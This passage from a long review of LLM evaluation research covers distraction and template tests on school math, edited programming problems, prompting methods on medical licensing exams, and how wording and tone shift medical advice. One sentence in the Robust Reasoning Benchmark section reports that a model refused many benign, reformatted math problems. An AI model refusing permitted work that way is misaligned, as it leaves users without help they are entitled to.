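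Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tested models with more tightly controlled distractions in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* The distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on strong distractions made models more robust.

### Templates with new names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that models did well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, added conditions to keep the answers sensible, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models with eight worked demonstrations.

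They also added clauses that make the problem harder. For example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. Another then takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, the added clause should not affect the answer, like the one about the smaller kiwis.

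The next table gives the percentage of problems solved by six of the models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were early reasoning models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses that matter | A clause that should not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
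| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Scores stayed close to those on the original questions when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most, and models often turned it into a step in the calculation. For example, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview calculated what he would have paid last year.

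When the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, the stronger models' scores did not recover, though some weaker models improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

### Chance, larger numbers and the effect of new versions

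The average drop with new names and numbers is much weaker evidence than it appears. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalyzed the published scores. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on only 100 original questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, so its drop of 5.9 points could be chance. By the paper's test, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

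Two of those four results, for the untuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, look doubtful. The table by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives each model exactly the same scores on the new versions of the questions as its instruction-tuned counterpart, even though their scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points respectively. The identical figures may be a copying error.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new numbers could be larger than the old ones. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. Using separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new range and 86.6% with a range closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop, although it comes from one template. For Llama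 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the wider spread of scores on harder problems as a sign of pattern matching. But the variance of a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so it rises automatically as accuracy falls from 90% toward 50%.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, all with under 30 billion weights. Their analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, which makes it better at detecting small differences. New names and numbers had a significant effect on eight models. After the researchers accounted for larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of them.

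Długosz and colleagues then changed the style of the worked demonstrations to look for causes of the drop in performance. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. For the smallest Gemma model, a layout that first listed the given quantities removed the drop, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

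In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so the relevant measure is how often a model that has solved a question also solves a version with different names. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to do so, even though the numbers stayed the same and the arithmetic was no harder. This is a fair point about single answers, but it is weaker evidence of memorization, since a small shift in probabilities can change an answer whether or not the original question was in the training data.

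### When an irrelevant clause may be relevant

The statistical objections do not apply to GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on it. The remaining dispute is whether the added clauses were irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the post used new ones. Opus 4.6 wrote clauses modelled on the three published examples for 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 classified each clause by whether it could reasonably affect the answer. It classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change the player's score. In an accepted one, four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some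 of the girls.

The large drop reappeared with all 945 clauses. With the 117 accepted clauses, accuracy fell by at most two points, a drop not distinguishable from zero for any model. GPT-4o is the same model that lost about 32 points in Apple's test, so progress since 2024 can't explain the difference.

The filter could also have removed clauses that were irrelevant but tempting, leaving an easier test. A second judge, Opus 4.6, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and their decisions often differed. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With 117 questions, the experiment can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of three or four.

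Ambiguous wording does not excuse every error in Apple's examples. A small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, and last year's prices do not affect what Liam pays now. The question of how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each is less clear, because a reader may wonder why it mentions the donation. Every number in a school problem usually has a purpose, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to use the number five in the kiwi problem.

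### Edits that a model should obey

Low sensitivity to wording does not prove that a model understands a problem. A program that answered 190 to every problem about fruit picked over three days would give the same answer when names changed or irrelevant sentences were added, but it would also wrongly answer 190 after "twice" was changed to "half". A test of reliability therefore has to measure separately how often the answer stays right when the meaning is unchanged and how often the model gives the new right answer when the meaning changes.

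Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models kept giving a familiar answer after the task had changed. They took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing job-interview questions, and edited them in up to ten successive steps. One series of edits deleted text, another replaced a common word with an obscure technical term, and a third swapped a word that could change the task, such as "max" for "min". Six models, three of them reasoning models, wrote programs for the edited problems. The researchers ran the programs on the original tests, so any that passed had solved the original problem.

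After a meaning-changing swap, 46% of the programs still passed when the function kept its original, descriptive name, compared with 34% when it had a neutral name. The name apparently points the model to the standard problem and sometimes outweighs the edited description. Deleting text had little effect as long as the name remained, with about 85% of programs still passing.

Ismailov and Asanova count every failure on the original tests as adaptation, which probably overstates how well models adapt. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed even before any edits, and a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. Other errors could understate adaptation. Claude Sonnet 4 made the swaps after being asked for a subtle change, so some may not have altered the task, and later swaps could undo earlier ones. The 46% is therefore a rough estimate of how often models miss meaningful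 edits, and it could be too high or too low.

The obscure terms are a poorer test. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". When "characters" was replaced with "phonemes" (units of speech sound), every model still split the text at spaces, and a human programmer might reasonably do the same. However, the reasoning models often changed their explanations to fit the new terms but still wrote a program that solved the old problem.

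According to the paper's summary, reasoning models were less sensitive to meaning-changing swaps. But the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning helps or hurts here.

More recently, Qwen3.5 models failed in the same way when they were asked for the opposite of a film review's sentiment and gave its true sentiment instead. Farajidizaji and Raina scored those answers against the changed task, which makes their result easier to interpret.

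### Recall or distraction

GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on versions with new numbers, so it was not reciting memorized answers. Memorized answers also can't explain its fall to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, which used the same templates with new numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues claim, more subtly, that models reproduce familiar steps. Subtracting the five small kiwis fits this claim, since many school problems mention items that have to be taken away. It also fits simple distraction, in which the model can solve the problem but gives weight to the wrong fact. Three results favor distraction as the main cause of errors with irrelevant sentences. In GSM-IC, the right answer almost always appeared among 20 attempts, and a simple instruction improved the score. In the LessWrong test, removing the clauses that a reader might take seriously eliminated most of the drop. Ambiguity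 can't explain all of these errors, though, because a remark about shoe size also lowered the 2022 model's accuracy.

Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The answers often contradicted the lengths the same models gave when asked directly, and depended partly on which river was mentioned first. Chain-of-thought prompting made the answers more consistent with those lengths.

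The programming results are the best evidence for recall. The models ignored a new word rather than giving too much weight to an added fact, and they did so more often when a familiar function name was present. Recall and distraction can therefore both occur, and a test for either one needs an edit that can reveal it. Adding an irrelevant sentence, for example, cannot reveal that a model ignores every change, because the model is supposed to ignore that sentence.

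### Newer models and harder problems

Recent models sometimes still lose accuracy on the older tests. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the recent models it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, though larger numbers may again explain part of the gap. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of edited school problems in Bangla, the best open models scored over 85% on problems with new numbers. Most scored below 80% when an edit added an operation, which makes the problem harder for anyone.

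The best models have little room to improve on school problems. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, puts their accuracy on GSM8K above 95%. Current models also solve problems far harder than any in GSM-IC or GSM-Symbolic. By late 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had correctly answered 80.0% of a set of Olympiad-level questions, according to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The claim that language models cannot do more than memorized school arithmetic is no longer tenable.

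*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of wording and layout on harder problems, taken from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. It altered the problems in 13 ways that keep the answer the same, such as inserting "not not" before a word, reversing the text or mixing in a second problem. Where the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. These losses are weak evidence about ordinary rewording, because much of the test measures whether a model can unscramble text, and answers that reached the length limit counted as wrong.

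*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the commercial models tested. Accuracy fell most on school arithmetic, perhaps because a single wrong character can change a quantity. Each task had only 100 questions, so the comparison between models is rough.

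Olympiad problems each come in one carefully edited wording. A high score on them shows that a model can reason through difficult mathematics presented that way, but does not measure how often the model would change its answer when a problem is paraphrased, or keep the same answer when "twice" becomes "half".

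## Prompting methods on medical exam questions

Researchers have tried all the main prompting methods on medical licensing exams, which allow models to be compared with people. On MedQA, a question set based on the United States exam, the pass mark is about 60% and experts score about 87%. One multiple-choice question describes a nine-year-old boy who develops a fever three days after chemotherapy for leukemia. His leukemia cells carry t(9;22), an exchange of material between chromosomes 9 and 22, and he has too few of the white blood cells that fight infection. The test-taker must choose the factor that points most strongly to a poor outcome: his age, the chromosome findings (the correct answer), the fever and low cell count, or his condition when doctors first saw him.

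| Method | What the prompt adds to this question |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Answer: among A through D, the answer is" |
| Task description | A statement that this is a licensing exam question with one correct option |
| Few-shot | Several other exam questions, each with its correct letter |
| Few-shot chain of thought | The same questions, each with an explanation before the letter |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step", then a second call that asks for the letter |

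Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, gave the question to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with three different reasoning prompts. When asked for "inductive reasoning", the model wrote that children with leukemia generally do better than adults, noted the chromosome change and correctly chose B. When asked to think "like a medical expert", it wrote that children under ten relapse much more often, and chose A. It also chose A when asked to derive the differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. The model used greedy decoding, so the change in prompt caused it to make opposite claims about the boy's age.

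### Medical trigger phrases

Liévin and colleagues first tried 30 prompts on 100 MedQA validation questions, and accuracy ranged from 31% to 48%. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about five points. They then ran the three best phrases, the standard one and its "medical expert" version on full-sized tests from MedQA, MedMCQA (short questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of research papers).

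| Request to reason | 100 MedQA validation questions | MedQA test | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 46.0% | 44.0% | 73.2% |
| Let's think step by step | 40% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| … like a medical expert | 43% | 46.8% | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Step by step inductive reasoning | 48% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Differentiate step by step like a medical expert | 47% | 45.6% | 37.1% | 58.0% |
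| Derive the differential diagnosis | 48% | 45.1% | 42.1% | 55.6% |

On the 1,273 MedQA test questions, all six prompts scored within two points of one another. The three phrases that had scored highest on the 100 validation questions scored lowest on the test. Their early lead was probably luck, which is common when researchers pick the best of many prompts using a small sample.

Prompting for reasoning lowered accuracy on the other two tests, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. MedMCQA questions average only 13 words and mostly ask for a single fact, so they require little reasoning. On PubMedQA, accuracy varied by more than ten points depending on the phrase used to request reasoning, but even with the best phrase it was seven points lower than without a request.

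The six prompts had similar average scores on MedQA, and none scored above 47.1%. A majority vote over their answers scored 50.0%, so they must have failed on partly different questions. The same vote did worse than the direct prompt on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, where the direct prompt was clearly the best or close to it.

Liévin and colleagues also gave five examples to Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code. It scored 56.6% on MedQA when the examples contained only answers and 56.2% when they contained reasoning. Including reasoning raised the score only with self-consistency, which takes a vote over several sampled chains of thought. With 100 chains per question, Codex reached 60.2%, just above the pass mark, though the standard error is 1.4 points. The share of chains that agreed on an answer was also a fairly good estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

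### What a doctor found in the chains

A hospital immunologist on the team read 50 chains of thought that text-davinci-002 wrote for MedQA questions, 16 of which led to the right answer and 34 to a wrong one. For each chain, the doctor recorded whether it contained at least one sound example, and at least one faulty example, of reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Found at least once | 16 chains with right answers | 34 chains with wrong answers |
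|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Most of the wrong answers came with some correct medical content, which can make a bad chain persuasive. Nearly half of the chains behind wrong answers never narrowed the options to one, so the model's final letter was close to a guess. The model favored certain letters in these guesses. When text-davinci-002 answered directly, it chose C and D too often and A too rarely, and it showed a similar pattern after the researchers shuffled the options.

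One reader judged all 50 chains, so the counts depend on that person's standards. They also can't show whether the written steps determined the answer.

### Med-PaLM and trained input vectors

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google (2022) ran a similar comparison with a stronger model in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. They used Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM with 540 billion weights, and had clinicians help write the examples and their reasoning. For self-consistency, the model generated 11 chains of thought per question.

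| Test | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning | Reasoning and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA | 79.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |

As with Codex, a single chain of thought did not help on MedQA, but a vote across several chains did. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 chains per question and withheld the 45% of answers on which the chains agreed least. Accuracy on the remaining answers was 82.5%.

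Flan-PaLM achieved the 67.6% that people often attribute to Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues built Med-PaLM to give better long answers to the health questions that ordinary people ask, using a method called instruction prompt tuning. A language model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, and an ordinary prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to existing tokens. Prompt tuning adds a few extra vectors at the start of the input, and training adjusts their numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed. The trained vectors work like an opening instruction that no sequence of words could express exactly. The ordinary prompt, with its instructions and examples, comes after them.

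Training Med-PaLM's vectors took just 40 questions with example answers written by clinicians. A second panel of clinicians then judged answers to 140 consumer questions without knowing their source. Only one clinician rated each answer. They found 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of the clinicians'. The share of answers that might lead to harm fell from 29.7% for Flan-PaLM to 5.8% for Med-PaLM. However, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content, slightly more than Flan-PaLM's 16.1% and far more than the clinicians' 1.4%. Training the vectors apparently taught the model what a careful, complete answer looks like without correcting its facts, roughly as Min and colleagues' work on demonstrations would suggest.

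For Med-PaLM 2, Google went back to changing the model's weights. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the training data included MedQA's training questions. The model scored 86.5% on MedQA.

### Medprompt step by step

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, set out to beat Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and a better prompt, without any medical training. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with five fixed examples. The Microsoft team's method, Medprompt, raised this to 90.2%. It starts with preparation that happens only once:

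1. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector, as in Liu, Shen and colleagues' method of finding similar examples.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
3. Software discards every question that GPT-4 got wrong, since its reasoning there is probably faulty.

For each new exam question, Medprompt then does the following:

4. Software finds the five remaining training questions whose vectors are closest to that of the new question. The distance between vectors v and w is 1 − (v · w)/(‖v‖‖w‖), which is zero if they point in the same direction.
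5. Those five questions go into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
6. Software shuffles the new question's options, and GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and picks one.
7. After five rounds with different shuffles, the most common answer wins.

For the boy with leukemia, step 4 might find other questions about childhood cancers. In step 6, the chromosome findings might be option B in one round and option D in the next. A model that can identify the correct answer will choose it whatever its letter, while one that just tends to pick the letter D will spread its votes over different options and usually get the question wrong.

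Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure their effect on MedQA. The chains of thought contributed 3.4 points, the few-shot examples 2.2 and the shuffled vote another 2.2. The chains therefore account for about 44% of these gains and the other two for 28% each. This split is approximate because the parts overlap, and adding them in a different order could have given different numbers.

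The quality of the examples seems to have mattered more than their similarity to the question. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when every question came with the same five examples, containing reasoning GPT-4 had written itself, and there was no voting. Choosing similar examples and voting together added 3.3 points. If voting accounts for 2.2 of those, similarity added about one. When the examples instead contained reasoning that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, GPT-4 scored 83.8%, 3.1 points lower than with its own reasoning, which was longer and more detailed.

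A complicated prompt can overfit the questions used to develop it, as Liévin and colleagues' phrases did with their 100 questions. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a fifth of each of nine medical datasets until they had finalized Medprompt. The method averaged 91.3% on these unseen questions and 90.6% on the others. It also raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt in fields such as law, accounting and nursing, so little about it is specific to medicine.

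### The same methods with a reasoning model

A year later, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA when prompted with only each question and its options, as Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report in *From Medprompt to o1*. Memorized questions can't explain all of its success, because it also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data cutoff.

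Because o1-preview's answers vary from run to run, Nori and colleagues tested each prompting method on MedQA three times. Including five examples in the prompt clearly lowered accuracy. Across all the medical tests, examples had mixed effects but lowered accuracy on average, while a detailed description of the task helped slightly. Voting over several runs with the answer options shuffled was the only part of Medprompt that helped on every test. It averages out some of the model's random errors rather than telling the model how to reason, as the other two parts do.

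The prompt could still affect how long o1-preview reasoned. One version said the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as fast as possible. Another asked the model to take its time and said the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake. The second prompt led to longer reasoning and generally higher accuracy. As with adding a trigger phrase, switching between these prompts changes the instructions as well as the wording.

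More accurate methods cost more to run on all 1,273 MedQA questions. GPT-4o with a few examples answered 88% correctly for about $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes 96% for about $500.

### Exam scores in 2026

Top MedQA scores have hardly changed since then. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, measured 96.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, with a plain instruction to return one letter. Scores have little room to rise, and some of the test's questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

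More reasoning no longer makes a clear difference either. Freyer and colleagues ran three other models at low and high reasoning effort. Accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.3 points for two models and fell by 0.9 for the third, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The rule for handling failed responses had a larger effect. GLM-5 scored 89.7% when every failed or unreadable first response counted as wrong, and 95.0% when the researchers let it try again.

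Having different models vote on an answer does not help much. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a vote by twelve models was right on 88.0% of questions from four medical tests, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The weaker models could outvote the stronger ones.

Scores from different studies can differ by more than any of these gains. *MedPRMBench* (2026) gives 92.1% on MedQA for GPT-5.4 and 87.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, both well below o1-preview's score from 2024. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a far smaller model than either. It is very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.5 has less medical knowledge than a model with nine billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same in both studies, 69.5% and 67.5%, so the discrepancy more plausibly comes from the prompts, the amount of reasoning or the scoring than from a difference in the questions.

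The gap is wider still for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested versions with 4 and 27 billion weights on MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by 5.7%, and shuffling the options changed 59.1% of the answers and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points. The best method compared the probabilities of the options without letting the model write anything, the reverse of what Hua and colleagues found with Gemma-2. It reached 51.8% with the smaller version and 64.5% with the larger. With Nananukul and Kejriwal's prompt, however, the two versions scored 73.0% and 79.7% on MedMCQA and 74.8% and 77.4% on PubMedQA.

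Nananukul and Kejriwal used one prompt for all models so that differences in wording could not affect the comparison, but the same wording still affects models differently. They also removed the answer options, and average accuracy on three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop probably exaggerates how much the models depend on the options, because without them a question about the best next step can have several reasonable answers. The open-ended format is still closer to clinical practice, where doctors don't choose from a list of answers.

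The models may also be familiar with the published wording. When shown only the options, the strongest could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. Models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Accuracy was still high on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory can account for only a small part of the scores.

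GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly (96.9%), giving one response to one wording of each question. Even if a second wording had produced the same score, up to 80 answers could have changed between right and wrong, 40 in each direction. Without a score for a second wording, any number of answers could change. Exam questions are also written by examiners rather than patients. Freyer and colleagues did not reword the questions or repeat the runs of the generative models, and they recommend that future studies do both.

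## How the wording of a case or question changes medical answers

Examiners write the patient descriptions in exam questions, but in practice doctors choose how to phrase instructions to a model, and patients choose how to ask a question, which symptoms to mention and what tone to use. Only some of these choices might carry medical information. A patient who writes that the pain is "really" bad may be in worse pain, so a change in the model's answer may be appropriate. A study of medical wording therefore has to show that a rewritten text still describes the same patient, which is harder than checking that a reworded arithmetic problem still has the same answer.

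### "Final", "main" or "primary" diagnosis

Changing one word in the instructions changed how often early open models diagnosed patients correctly. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the hospital records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis) or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis). The models had to name the condition from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports. The researchers tested only 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2, because privacy rules prevented them from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI.

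When the instructions asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", the model WizardLM lost 10.6 points of accuracy on cholecystitis, while Llama 2 Chat gained 7.0 on diverticulitis. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 5.2. These are the largest changes across three models and four conditions. But chance would rarely produce a drop of 10.6 points among the 648 patients with cholecystitis in the records.

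The three terms should have led to the same answer here, because Hager and colleagues kept only patients whose discharge summary listed one of the four conditions first and excluded anyone with two of them. The terms are not always interchangeable, since a hospital patient can have one primary diagnosis and several others.

Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis also varied by up to 18.0 points when the researchers changed the order of the examination, laboratory results and scan reports. The best order differed between conditions, so a doctor would have needed to suspect the diagnosis already to choose the right order. The model did 21.6 points better on pancreatitis when given only the history and laboratory results than when given everything. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

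The wording of instructions still affects the answers of small open models. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three such models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, on six invented emergencies that worsened over three stages. The instructions came in 21 versions, which differed in features such as politeness, punctuation and urgency. At each stage, the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care.

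In every model, the probabilities of actions shifted more than those of diagnoses. At the last stage, the top-ranked action differed from the one under the neutral instructions in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and the general instructions that came with the prompt.

That range probably overstates the danger. Someone with pneumonia and sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen at once, so the treatment may be the same whichever comes first. Some versions also told the model how much risk to accept, which changed the task, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness. Harada did not assess whether the recommended actions were correct.

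### Asking whether a treatment works or does not work

Patients may ask whether a treatment works or whether it "does not work", depending on how hopeful they are. Yun and colleagues tested this change of framing on eight models that answered from the same trial summaries. It lowered agreement between answers by only about four percentage points, from 76.2% to 72.0%.

Yun and colleagues built 6,614 pairs of questions from the evidence in 368 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical trials. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as reporting a higher, lower, equal or uncertain outcome with the treatment. Two answers agreed if they fell into the same category. Some of the disagreements are therefore mild, since a change from "no difference" to "uncertain" counts the same as one from "better" to "worse".

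A reader could easily miss the effect of framing, because two answers could draw on the same evidence, look equally well supported and still reach different conclusions. Pairs of answers cited almost the same trials whether or not the framing had changed. On a scale from zero to one, the overlap in citations was at most 0.04 lower when the framings were opposite.

Some question pairs in the study differ in more than wording. "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and the same question with "harmful" can both be correctly answered yes. "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work" give the model different evidence. These pairs alone would provide little evidence about the effect of wording, but agreement was lower for all twelve types of question, and the drop was largest for "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Even this pair is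 not quite neutral, because the second question presupposes that the treatment does not work well.

Framing reduced agreement between answers more in four-turn conversations than in single questions. For single questions, agreement was 75.4% between repeated answers and 72.4% between framings, a gap of 3.0 points. For conversations, the rates were 78.4% and 70.7%, a gap of 7.7 points. In the positive version, the user asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's good experience and favorable online reviews, asked for confirmation that it was safe, and finally thanked the model for recommending it. The negative version did the opposite. The gap widened with each turn for most models, but not for GPT-5.1.

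By the second turn, the two conversations contain different claims, so the effect is not due to wording alone. Still, a friend's experience is weak evidence next to clinical trials and should hardly change what a model concludes from them. The last message is also misleading, because the user thanks the model for advice it may never have given.

Yun and colleagues found that framing lowered agreement by 3.6 points with plain terms and 4.6 with technical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had expected framing to matter more when patients used everyday language. To create the plain versions, they had a model simplify the medical terms, so that "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer".

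This result comes from comparing plain questions with each other and technical questions with each other, so it does not show that a patient asking about womb cancer gets the same conclusion as a doctor asking about uterine carcinosarcoma. All the models also received documents that experts had selected, whereas a system that searches for its own evidence might find different documents for the two questions.

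### The same symptoms in a different tone

The description of the patient can vary more than the question can. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,954 cases, including posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, messages from cancer patients and exam-style descriptions. Rewritten versions brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral.

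Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians per scenario. The study treated their majority answer on the original text as correct. Each model answered three times with little or no sampling randomness, and the study used its most common answer. Chance variation between runs should therefore affect the results much less than in the study of framing.

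GPT-4o wrote the new versions. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases where gender could matter medically. Others changed the tone of texts in a patient's own words by adding either intensifiers such as "really" and "very" or hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The changes were small, although Gourabathina and colleagues call the intensified version colorful or emotionally expressive. In the example given to GPT-4o, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

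GPT-4o answered correctly 91.7% of the time on the original texts, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. When intensifiers were added, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives the average accuracy over the three questions for the Reddit posts. The last column covers all sources and all four kinds of rewriting, but only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

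| | Original posts | With intensifiers | With hedges | Change where physicians' majority advice was stable (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% | −1.3 |

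The physicians' scores also fell, by 5.0 points with intensifiers, but part of that drop comes from the scoring. The right answer was the majority vote of the three physicians who read the original text. On a yes-or-no question, at most one of them could be marked wrong, so their joint score on any original text was at least two thirds. The physicians who read the rewritten versions had no such advantage. The true effect of tone on physicians is therefore probably smaller than 5.0 points, and GPT-4o's loss was at least twice as large.

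Tone can also be legitimate evidence. If "very" indicates a more serious symptom, different advice may be appropriate, and the physicians' majority view on the original text is then the wrong standard for the reworded version. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority gave the same advice for both versions. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average. On whether the patient should come in, GPT-4o lost 6.0 points and Qwen2.5 lost 16.3.

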